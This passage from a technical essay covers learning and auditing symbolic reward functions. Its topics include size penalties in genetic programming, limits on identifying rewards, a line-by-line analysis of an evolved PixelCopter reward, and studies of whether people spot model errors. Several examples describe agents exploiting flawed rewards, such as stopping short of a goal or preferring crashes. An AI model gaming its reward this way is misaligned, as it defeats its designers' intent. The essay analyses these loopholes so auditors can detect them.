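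The penalty may have missed them for several reasons. BASIL stops once it finds a nearly optimal policy, which for the car took only seven generations, so evolution had little time to remove them. Each evaluation averages just five episodes, and random differences in return may be larger than the penalty for a predicate. BASIL also keeps an archive with separate places for policies of different lengths, so a long policy can survive even when a shorter one scores better. The archive gives people a choice of policies, as a Pareto front does, but it weakens the pressure toward short ones. Even with a size penalty, the final policy still needs to be simplified before anyone reads it.

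The table compares what restrains size in each system.

| System | What it produces | What a candidate needs to survive | What restrains size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP search (Niekum) | Reward program | Agents that are seldom hungry | Nothing mentioned |
| LISR (Sheikh and colleagues) | Reward formula | High return over an episode | Cap of three layers |
| Reward trees (Bewley and Lecue) | Decision tree for reward | Agreement with preference pairs | Cap on leaves, then a penalty per leaf |
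| GRACE (Sapora and colleagues) | Reward in Python | Separation of expert from other states | No size term |
| REvolve (Hazra and colleagues) | Reward in Python | Agents that people prefer | No size term |
| R2E (Chang and colleagues) | Reward in Python | Agents that perform the task well | No size term, but one prompt asks for simplicity |
| BASIL (Shahnazari and colleagues) | Policy as a list of rules | High return | Penalty per predicate and a cap on rules |

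Among the systems that learn rewards, only the reward trees explicitly penalize size, and they don't use evolution. LISR sets a cap but doesn't penalize size below it. The newer systems rely on the language model's tendency to write reasonable code. Programmers usually write code for other people to read, and a language model trained on their code may produce similarly readable code, which could explain why the published rewards have sensible structure without any parsimony pressure. But researchers can't adjust this tendency as they would a penalty coefficient.

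None of these systems runs GP directly on recorded preference pairs with a penalty on size, though the components for doing so exist. Fitness could be the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs plus a penalty per node. Evaluating a formula would only require computing its totals for the recorded clips, so a run could try tens of thousands of formulas, whereas REvolve trained about a hundred agents. Never training an agent during the search saves this computation but is also the main risk. Bewley and Lecue's car had a short, readable reward fitted to hundreds of human choices, and it still learned to stay in its corridor with the goal behind it. A GP formula fitted to the same recordings could easily reflect the same coincidence, and a penalty on size might even favour it if "stay in the corridor" were shorter to write than the real goal.

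## Whether favouring short formulas finds the intended reward

To run GP on recorded preference pairs with a penalty on size, a developer could minimise this objective:

mean Bradley-Terry loss + λ × size

λ is the penalty for each node, so a longer formula scores better than a shorter one only if it lowers the mean loss by more than λ per extra node.

An invented example shows how favouring short formulas affects a term that matters. People compare clips of a delivery robot, each measured for progress and collisions. The two candidate rewards are progress, which has one node, and progress − 2 × collisions, which has five. The table lists four preference pairs, with differences calculated as the preferred clip's value minus the rejected clip's.

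| Difference in progress | Difference in collisions | Loss with progress | Loss with progress − 2 × collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.313 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| Mean | | 0.451 | 0.134 |

Most of the gap comes from the pair in which the person accepted less progress to avoid a collision, because a reward for progress alone predicts the opposite choice. The collision term lowers the mean loss by 0.316 and adds four nodes, so the formula scores better without it whenever λ exceeds 0.316 / 4 = 0.079.

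The length penalty can also weaken a term before deleting it. The formula progress − collisions has three nodes and a mean loss of 0.249. If it is also in the population, the five-node formula wins only when λ is below 0.057. Between 0.057 and 0.101 the three-node formula wins, and the robot gets half the intended penalty for a collision, because the two extra nodes needed to multiply by 2 add more to the length penalty than they take off the loss.

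Now suppose there are 100 pairs, and only the last two in the table involve collisions. The collision term reduces the loss on those two pairs by the same amount as before, but the reduction is now averaged over 100 pairs, so the threshold for choosing between the original two candidates falls from 0.079 to about 0.003. A λ of 0.01 would keep the collision term in the small dataset and delete it in the large one. If no pair involved a collision, any positive λ would delete the term.

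Size pressure first removes terms for events that rarely appear in the data. This is bad for safety, because a competent robot seldom collides with anything and the people recording it will try to prevent collisions. The collision term has four nodes, so its size penalty is the same whether a collision would scratch a door or injure a child.

### Ways to keep a rare term

One remedy is to keep the whole Pareto front instead of choosing a single λ. With 98 collision-free pairs, half with a progress lead of 3 and half with a lead of 2, the mean loss is 0.102 for the progress formula and 0.090 for the version with collisions. Neither dominates the other, so an auditor would see both.

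But the search may also find 2 × progress, which has three nodes and a loss of 0.033, so the five-node collision formula is no longer on the front. Doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. It only makes the formula's predictions more confident, and with 98 easy pairs this lowers the loss by more than treating collisions correctly does. A developer can prevent this by fitting a scale to every formula and leaving the scale out of the node count. The collision formula ranks all 100 pairs correctly, so its loss can then approach zero, while progress alone can't get below 0.030.

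Someone still has to choose a formula from the front. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a physics paper, drew its equations from 25 runs of PySR and required them to behave well over the whole range of the data. When several equations were about equally accurate and complex but had visibly different shapes, it chose the one closest to a neural network's predictions. An auditor could similarly compare short reward formulas with a neural reward model trained on the same pairs, though that model may also have learned little from two collisions.

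Another remedy is to give rare pairs more weight in the loss. If each of the two collision pairs counts 49 times, they make up half of the total weight and the threshold returns to 0.079. But mistakes in those pairs also count 49 times. If the person misclicked on the pair where the safer clip made less progress, the collision term would increase the loss on the two pairs combined, and the weighting would make that increase larger. Collecting more comparisons that involve collisions is safer but takes people's time. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) suggests reducing the number of questions by using active learning to pick the most informative pairs. Both approaches require somebody to realise that collisions are the rare case worth attention.

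A developer could also protect chosen terms, for example by exempting a collision term from the size penalty or by evolving only the rest of the formula. This guarantees that the term appears, but not that its weight is right. The evolved part could even reward collisions and cancel the protected term. Protecting terms also doesn't help with hazards that nobody identified beforehand.

Taking the term out of the trade-off would protect it more strictly. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) learns separate rewards from a target population and a protected group, then maximises the first group's reward while guaranteeing a minimum for the other. By analogy, a developer could learn a formula for collisions from a separate set of comparisons and limit its value during training. Progress could then not make up for collisions beyond the limit, however short its formula,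 but someone would have to choose the limit and collect the additional data.

### What the data leave undetermined

More data would solve the problem of rare collisions, but even unlimited data may not single out one formula. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, which made the goal square hard to recognise in Jenner and Gleave's grid world. The potential Φ is a function of the state and must be zero where an episode ends. Over an episode, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent doesn't control the starting state, so every policy's return from it shifts by the same amount.

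Suppose a shaping reward uses minus the distance to a goal as its potential, with no discounting. Each metre towards the goal then adds 1 and each metre away subtracts 1, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth. If the reward didn't penalise moving away, the agent could collect it forever without reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping with a potential preserves the optimal policy, and that any other added reward may change it unless one assumes more about the environment.

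Parsimony pressure can help find the intended reward. A reward of 1 at the goal takes one node if "at the goal" is an input, while the shaped version, goal + distance − next distance, takes five. If both fit the data equally well, the length penalty favours the first, which is easier to read.

The shaped and unshaped rewards may not fit equally well, because people often judge short clips that end before the robot reaches the goal. When both clips in a pair end early, the unshaped reward gives each of them zero and predicts 50%, while the shaped reward favours the clip that ends closer to the goal. If people choose that clip, the shaped formula has the lower loss, and λ determines whether this outweighs the penalty for its extra terms. The terms in the final formula may therefore depend on where the clips were cut.

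*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards remain possible given different kinds of data. A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow the possibilities to a set of rewards but not to a single one. The table gives some of the paper's results for unlimited data.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
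|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all possible clips | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of all possible clips | Positive scaling at least, and in some environments any change that preserves zero and the order of rewards |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs more often when the stakes are low | Shaping, rewards for unreachable transitions, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |

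The first row is surprisingly favourable to preference data, but that result depends on comparing clips of different lengths, including an empty clip. If all the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step still doesn't affect the comparisons.

Noisy choices are more informative than error-free ones. How often people choose A over B indicates how much better A is, while error-free choices show only which is better. Suppose that every episode gives a single reward of 0, 2 or 3. Replacing these with 0, 4 and 9 preserves their order but can change which action is best. With the original rewards, an action that always gives 2 is better than an even gamble between 0 and 3, which averages 1.5. With the new rewards, the same action gives 4, which is worse than the gamble's average of 4.5. However, using the extra information in noisy choices requires an accurate model of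 how people make mistakes.

The ambiguity may be harmless if the agent stays in the environment where the data came from. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy there, though error-free comparisons are not enough in some environments. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose a robot's action leads equally often to a dry floor and a wet one. Rewards of 1 for either outcome have the same average as rewards of 3 for dry and −1 for wet, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two versions. In a building where the floor is always wet, the action earns 1 under the first version and −1 under the second.

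Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave an action's expected reward completely unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to that action. The result depends on rewards that can vary with the next state, so a developer could avoid the problem by leaving next-state variables out of the inputs, if the task doesn't need them.

Skalse and colleagues say that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others. Parsimony pressure is such a bias, so on a kind of floor that nobody recorded, the robot would follow the shortest formula for the recorded floors.

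Limited data leaves much more undetermined. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons identify only those changes to a model's parameters that affect reward differences. If both clips in every pair have the same number of collisions, the weight on collisions could be anything. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. If people compare warehouse clips only with each other, and street clips only with each other, their choices don't establish how good a street clip is compared with a warehouse clip, although a formula will still give an answer.

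### Preferences and mistakes

So far, we have assumed that people's choices reflect what they want, apart from random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a preference for simplicity could recover a person's reward function without that assumption.

They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. An observer who knows the policy looks for a pair that produces it, so that p(R) equals the policy. If p can be anything, then every reward fits, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. Three of the compatible pairs are plainly absurd:

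- The reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and follows the observed policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Researchers usually try to exclude absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible planner-reward pair produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs need only the policy and a few short instructions, so their complexity is very close to this minimum. In a talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour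 tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational."

They also show that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Suppose someone plays chess fairly well and wants to win. The same moves could come from a player who wants to lose but pursues every aim backwards. The programs describing these two players differ by a couple of minus signs, so their lengths are almost the same.

The argument assumes that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as negation are short to write, because one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. The claim that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd pairs is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the intricacy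 of human biases, people's disagreements about what is rational, and the failure of thinkers over thousands of years to find a simple method.

Critics object that this evidence shows only that a sensible account is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, they argue, and a person's real wants and biases might be the shortest description that generates it. They add that a similar argument would seem to undermine physics, since "everything happens as it happened" could count as a law, yet physicists rely on simplicity with great success. The reply is that physicists need accurate predictions, while anyone who wants to serve a person's preferences must also know which of the person's actions were mistakes. Two accounts can predict every action equally well and still disagree completely about which ones were mistakes.

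The objection weakens the conjecture but not the point about opposites, which holds however complex the true pair is. However, a modest assumption, such as that people usually pursue what they want, is enough to exclude the backwards chess player. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding such "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply.

Even knowing the type of irrationality may not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when agents do not discount future rewards at the standard constant rate, their behaviour generally contains too little information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. This includes agents that discount hyperbolically, which many psychologists think describes people better than a constant rate does.

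This argument applies less strongly to preference pairs than to ordinary behaviour. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the planner by assuming that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. The data can't confirm this assumption, because the predicted probabilities would not change if the reward were negated and people tended to choose the worse clip. But the assumption is reasonable for people who have been asked to pick the better clip. If a developer makes it, the negated reward and a constant zero reward both fit the data badly.

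The problem remains for mistakes that the model leaves out. If reviewers often miss collisions at the edge of the screen, for example, their choices will look like those of people who care little about collisions. The correct explanation needs both a collision term and an account of what reviewers notice. The wrong explanation needs neither, so a search that minimises loss and size will favour it. A search that evolves only the reward can't represent the correct one at all. Knox and colleagues' finding that regret predicts choices better than summed reward is a milder case, since it also concerns how people judge clips rather than what they want.

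### The case for short formulas

There is nevertheless a good argument for some pressure on size, which is that long formulas can fit noise. The minimum description length principle makes this precise. Imagine sending the recorded data to someone as briefly as possible by first sending a formula and then whatever is needed to correct its predictions. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, writes the total length as:

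L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the length of the formula, and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections, which equals the total loss (the negative log-likelihood). Both are measured in nats, a unit of information like the bit, so nobody has to choose λ. A formula with k nodes and n distinct symbols takes k × ln(n) nats, plus the nats needed to encode its numbers. Desmond criticises Pareto fronts for not specifying how much accuracy justifies an extra node, and considers PySR's score a made-up substitute for such a rule.

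For the robot, progress − 2 × collisions has five nodes and five distinct symbols, so its structure takes 5 × ln(5) = 8.0 nats, and the number 2 adds 0.7, for a total of 8.7. Progress alone takes 0 nats. The collision term saves only 1.3 nats on the two collision pairs, so this criterion also deletes it. With 14 collision pairs, seven of each kind, the term would save 8.9 nats and would stay.

The criterion uses the total loss instead of the mean, so, unlike with a fixed λ, these 14 pairs are enough however many other pairs there are. With the mean loss and a λ of 0.01, the term would need 8 collision pairs out of 100 but 64 out of 1,000. A developer who uses a fixed λ can get the same benefit by dividing λ by the number of pairs.

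Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, compared description length with other criteria for choosing a formula, using seven known functions. They drew 100 noisy data points from each function and replaced random parts of the true formula until they had 100 wrong formulas that fitted these points better than the true one. Choosing by training error did worst on nearly every function. Choosing by description length gave the lowest or nearly the lowest test error on six of the seven, and the shortest formulas.

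This is good evidence that favouring simple formulas helps when a compact true formula exists and the data are noisy. But the test was designed to penalise overfitting, and the true formula was always among the candidates. The test inputs also came from the same ranges as the training inputs, whereas a trained agent may reach inputs outside those ranges.

Soltani and colleagues also tested the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalise a formula only for its fitted constants. In units of total loss, the Akaike criterion adds 1 nat per constant, while the Bayesian one adds half the logarithm of the number of data points, or 2.3 nats for 100 points. The collision term reduces the loss on its two pairs by at most 1.6 nats, even with the best possible weight, so the Akaike criterion keeps it and the Bayesian one deletes it. But a penalty small enough to keep a real term after two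 examples will also keep more false ones, and in the tests the Akaike criterion was generally worse at choosing formulas that did well on new data.

A criterion can only choose among the formulas that a search finds. Desmond's method generates every possible formula up to a maximum size, which takes about 200 processor-hours for ten nodes. On a simple benchmark, it found a seven-node formula for the bell curve underlying the data. Only one of five other programs found the curve, and its formula had eleven nodes. Both robot formulas are small enough for such a search. If the best formula then left out collisions, an auditor would know that the cause was the data or the criterion, not an unlucky run of GP.

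None of this requires the intended reward to be simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a recent defence of Occam's razor by Sterkenburg, based on learning theory, which explicitly doesn't assume that the true or best hypothesis is simple. Sterkenburg's argument is that favouring simplicity helps avoid flukes when data are limited. The paper still expresses doubt that the razor has much relevance to decisions, partly because "simplicity" is so vague. Reward functions raise a further problem, because a reliable estimate of average accuracy gives little information about rare but serious errors.

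Favouring short programs worsened results in one reinforcement learning experiment. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with neural networks that had learned to replace parts of a training algorithm, such as the rule that updates an agent's parameters. They used PySR to find short programs that imitate these networks, then trained agents with the programs. The best-fitting program consistently gave better results than the one PySR selected by balancing fit against complexity.

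These programs were training algorithms, not rewards, and their data had no human noise. The network gave an exact output for every input, so a closer fit usually meant a better copy, and a penalty on size mostly discarded real detail. Human choices contain mistakes as well as detail, so Soltani and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to ordinary situations for a developer with a few hundred preference pairs. Goldie and colleagues' experience may be the better guide to collisions, because the small improvement in fit that the penalty discards could be what matters to the agent's behaviour.

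## What an auditor can establish by reading a short reward function

A penalty on size can remove an important term, but the remaining formula is short enough for an auditor to notice the omission. The delivery robot's reward, progress − 2 × collisions, has only two inputs, so an auditor can see that it leaves out noise, battery charge and how close the robot passes to people. It's much harder to find out what a neural reward model leaves out.

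The weights show how much of one quantity offsets another. If progress is in metres, one collision cancels two metres of progress. Bounds are also easy to find. On a ten-metre trip with at most three collisions, the reward is lowest at 0 − 6 = −6 and highest at 10 − 0 = 10. Interval arithmetic automates this by carrying the lowest and highest possible values through every operation. The resulting range contains every possible output, but it can be too wide when an input appears twice. For x between 0 and 1, for example, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. A solver, which is software that searches for inputs satisfying given conditions, can often find a tighter bound by proving that no input gives a reward above a certain value, such as 10.

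### Simple checks on driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies eight checks to reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of which it examines in detail. Most of the checks require only a description of the reward and some arithmetic, with no training.

One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions whose totals could be estimated give the crash a higher reward. The robot's reward fails the same check, because a collision halfway through a ten-metre trip earns it 5 − 2 = 3, while standing still earns 0. Researchers had written the driving rewards by hand and could read every term, but that did not prevent the mistake. Finding it still required someone to think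 of two runs and compare their total rewards.

An auditor can also calculate the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total reward. With a collision penalty of 2, the robot earns more by setting off than by staying parked, even if every trip ends in a crash. With a penalty of 20, a successful trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns −15, so the two choices are equal when 60% of trips succeed. Including the distance driven before crashes, this is one collision per 20 metres, the same number as the penalty.

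Even the strictest of the nine driving rewards allows a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine was for a racing game and shouldn't be judged by this comparison. One argument for lenient crash penalties is that, under harsher ones, an agent that still drives badly may learn not to move. *Reward (Mis)design* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

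Other checks depend more on knowledge of driving. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded a way of driving as well as its outcome, for instance by penalising lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. An auditor should also look for missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort, and for outcomes that are counted twice, as when separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both cover damage to the car.

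The formula alone is not enough for all eight manual checks. Only one of the ten publications examined in detail fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards beyond these checks. It describes one of them, checking whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, as impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests starting with software that generates critical traffic scenarios.

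### LISR's PixelCopter reward, line by line

Evolved programs can be much harder to read than these handwritten rewards. In PixelCopter, the player steers a pixel through a cavern. The game's own reward is 1 for each block passed and −1 for a crash, according to PyGame Learning Environment's *Pixelcopter*. LISR, which evolves reward trees while agents train on them, produced a different reward for this game. Sheikh and colleagues print it as a short program that takes seven measurements of the pixel and its surroundings, plus the agent's action. They write that it "appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positional variables".

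The table follows the program down to its last line, using the operator definitions in the paper's appendix.

| Value | How the program computes it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| p₃ | The smaller of tan(cos(distance to next block)) and cos(distance to ceiling) | −1.56 to 1 |
| x₁ | Minus the absolute difference between the action and p₃ | 0 or less |
| y₁ | A tenth of the largest of several numbers, one of which is 1 | 0.1 or more |
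| y₂ | The action squared | 0 or more |
| y₃ | 1 ÷ (vertical position ÷ 100), or 1 if the position is 0 | Negative only if the position is negative |
| x₂ | y₁ if y₃ is zero or negative, otherwise y₂ | 0 or more |
| z | 1 if x₁ and x₂ are exactly equal, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |

The last line returns the smaller of action ÷ 10 and z. Since x₁ is never positive and x₂ is never negative, they can be equal only if both are 0. And x₂ can be 0 only if the action is 0, because y₁ is at least 0.1. This leaves three cases:

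- If the action is 0, then action ÷ 10 is 0 and z is 0 or 1, so the reward is 0.
- If the action is a positive number, z is 0, so the reward is 0.
- If the action is a negative number, z is 0, so the reward is action ÷ 10.

The program therefore computes the smaller of action ÷ 10 and 0. Hugging Face's *Reinforce Agent playing Pixelcopter-PLE-v0* describes the game's two actions as flapping up and doing nothing. If LISR represents them as 0 and 1, which is the usual convention, the reward is always 0. If it used −1 and 1, the reward would be −0.1 for one action and 0 for the other. The pixel's position doesn't affect the reward in either case. The equality test lets the distances to the block and the ceiling make z equal to 1, but only when the action is 0, and then the smaller number is 0 anyway.

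This result assumes that "max" and "abs" have their usual meanings. The appendix doesn't define abs, and its definition of max misspells a function name and would not run. The meaning of max matters only if the vertical position can be negative, since otherwise the program never uses y₁.

A reward of 0 everywhere gives an agent no reason to prefer one action to another, so with actions of 0 and 1 this program could not have taught an agent to fly. That doesn't refute LISR's results, because Sheikh and colleagues present the program as an example of a tree at the end of training, and the final population may also contain new trees that selection has not yet tested. But their description of what the program relies on seems to be wrong, since its trigonometric functions have no effect on its output.

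Even so, the program is short enough that an auditor can settle the matter by reasoning about signs, which would be much harder with a neural network. Sheikh and colleagues suggest that symbolic rewards lend themselves to formal verification, and it works here. Interval arithmetic over all actions from 0 to 1 gives a reward between 0 and 0.1, because it can't rule out that x₁ and x₂ are equal. It gives exactly 0 when run separately for an action of 0 and an action of 1.

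### Other ways to misread a short program

The LISR program contains seven of its eight inputs, all except velocity, but its output depends on none of them except possibly the action. The inputs that appear in a formula are therefore only an upper limit on those that affect its output. The distance to the floor and the edges of the next block appear only in y₁, which is inviable code as long as the vertical position is never negative. To find such code, an auditor can replace each part of a program with a constant and rerun the program on recorded situations. If the output never changes, the part is probably useless, and a solver may be able to prove it. The proof is worth attempting because a branch that no recording used could still affect the output in a rare emergency.

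Protected division stops evolved programs from crashing when they divide by zero. LISR's version returns 1 whenever the result would be infinite or undefined, but leaves very large results alone. If a robot's reward includes 1 ÷ distance to the goal, this term is 100 at a distance of 0.01 metres but only 1 at the goal itself, so the robot would earn far more by stopping just short. The formula looks like a sensible incentive to approach the goal because the exception appears only in the definition of the division operator. For every division, an auditor should check whether the denominator can reach zero and, if it can, evaluate the formula at zero and on both sides of it.

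Thresholds create similar jumps. In the reward trees of Bewley and Lecue, the reward can change abruptly at the edge of a leaf. The algorithm considers only thresholds that occur as values in the recorded runs, so a threshold such as 5.84 may reflect where the recorded cars happened to be rather than a distance that matters. Equality tests are even more fragile, because two measured distances are almost never exactly equal and rounding can make a computer treat 0.1 + 0.2 as different from 0.3. A bonus for equality may therefore never be triggered, although the same test can succeed often if the inputs are whole numbers. An auditor can check for both problems by evaluating the reward just below, at and just above each boundary.

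A formula may also behave well on the recorded data and badly elsewhere. Suppose a robot's reward is distance × (4 − distance), where distance is measured to the nearest person, and all the recorded distances are below 2 metres. Within that range, keeping further away always earns more, as intended. Beyond 2 metres the reward falls, and beyond 4 metres it is negative, so the robot would earn the most by following someone at exactly 2 metres. An auditor could use a solver to look for any physically possible distance at which moving away lowers the reward. Reward trees are safer in this respect, because no input can give a reward outside the range of their leaf values. Bewley and Lecue also estimate a variance for each leaf's reward, which could help an auditor find the least reliable values.

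Several formulas can fit the data equally well and still give different rewards in new situations. If no recorded clip contains more than one collision, a penalty of 2 × collisions fits as well as 2 × collisions² or a flat 2 for one or more collisions. With three collisions, these penalties are 6, 18 and 2, and the flat penalty does nothing to discourage collisions after the first. An auditor can't see this ambiguity by reading only the selected formula, and so needs the other accurate formulas as well. A computer can then search for a situation in which their outputs differ widely, and a person can judge which of them is right. That judgement can also serve as a new preference pair.

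### Finding an equivalent reward that is easier to view

A reward with none of these faults can still be hard to read if shaping terms obscure a simple aim. Jenner and Gleave's preprocessing method adds its own potential-based shaping term, chosen to make the reward look as simple as possible without changing which policies are best.

In a corridor of four squares with the goal at one end, the shaped reward might be goal + distance − next distance, without discounting. The three forward moves have rewards of 1, 1 and 2, and the two backward moves have rewards of −1 each, so the average absolute reward is 1.2. Using the distance to the goal as the new potential adds next distance − distance, which cancels the shaping. Only the final move then has a nonzero reward, and the average absolute reward falls to 0.2.

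Jenner and Gleave's software finds the potential by gradient descent, usually representing it as a table or a small neural network. It needs only the reward's outputs, so it works on neural networks as well as formulas. One version minimises the average size of the reward, as in the corridor, so that most rewards are close to zero. Another minimises the difference between consecutive rewards, so that the reward varies smoothly. Neither covers everything that makes a reward easy to understand, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing the user the results of several versions.

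Preprocessing was tested on two rewards in a ten-by-ten grid, one for reaching a goal and one for following a particular path to it. Each reward was disguised with three kinds of shaping, including a random potential. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original reward in every case.

The results for learned rewards were much weaker. Jenner and Gleave trained some reward models on simulated preferences and others on expert demonstrations. Preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see in the models trained on preferences, but their rewards still looked very noisy. The models trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and no shaping term could remove the difference.

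In mountain car, where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, preprocessing simplified the learned rewards substantially but left some noise. The same preprocessing removed simple shaping from the true reward almost perfectly, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably comes from errors in the learned rewards. A reward that stays complicated after preprocessing may therefore deserve suspicion.

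These results are tentative because Jenner and Gleave judged the plots themselves and did not test whether other people understood the rewards better. They also plotted the mountain car rewards only along expert runs, so the plots might not show a loophole that no expert would use.

If the potential were a neural network, the simplified reward would include that network and would no longer be a short formula. A developer could instead search for a short formula for the potential. This may often be feasible, since a linear potential was enough in some of the mountain-car tests.

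### Whether people find the errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people notice the mistakes of a model they can read. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments.

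As expected, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at working out what it would predict (simulatability), which supports the case for short formulas. But they were no better at judging when to follow the model. In the first experiment, participants priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's prediction was far too high. Those who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

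Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants first estimated every price without the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, a message warned some participants about the unusual combination of rooms. The warning improved their estimates and again removed any significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't. An auditor could similarly judge how good a run is before looking at its reward.

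These participants were members of the public judging one prediction at a time, whereas an auditor looks for situations where a formula fails. Reading the weights helps with that. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the large weight on bathrooms to invent apartments that the model would overprice, and they note that this would have been harder with a model they couldn't read.

The task in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) is closer to an audit. Sixty-two people checked rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could follow them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. They were usually right when the rules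 were sound but usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss, and approving rules that permit a disaster is the worst mistake an auditor can make.

Participants didn't do significantly better when the rules were shorter, translated into indented English, or drawn as decision trees. The rules contained 17 to 49 symbols, so the study doesn't cover formulas as short as the delivery robot's. Temporal logic may also be harder to follow than a weighted sum. People familiar with formal methods did better but tended to be overconfident. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such rules interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

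Training helps, but it does not eliminate mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines misconceptions about a related logic, including among people trained in formal methods. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists reasoned less strictly about formulas that referred to real things. Meaningful names usually help an auditor, but a term called "safety" may get less scrutiny than one called x₇.

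In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Sometimes they saw only the reward functions, and sometimes they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of runs matches a person's. With the score, they were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that produced good agents, and 82% of them preferred having it. The sample is small, but the participants were specialists, and reading the reward functions was evidently not enough for them.

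If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a person ranks a successful ten-metre trip first, standing still second and a collision halfway third. The robot's reward gives these runs 10, 0 and 3, so two pairs match the person's ranking and one does not, for a score of 0.33. Raising the collision penalty to 6 lowers the collision run's total to −1 and raises the score to 1. Six metres of progress would still offset a collision, so a perfect score shows only that the reward matches the person's ranking of the runs they were given. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the research to people who adjust a reward by hand in Lunar Lander.

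### Proofs and automated tests

Since people miss errors even in simple models, it makes sense to have a computer do as much of the checking as possible. Little or no published work seems to prove properties of learned reward formulas. The closest recent work concerns language models trained on verifiable rewards, where a program called a verifier checks each answer and gives a reward if it passes.

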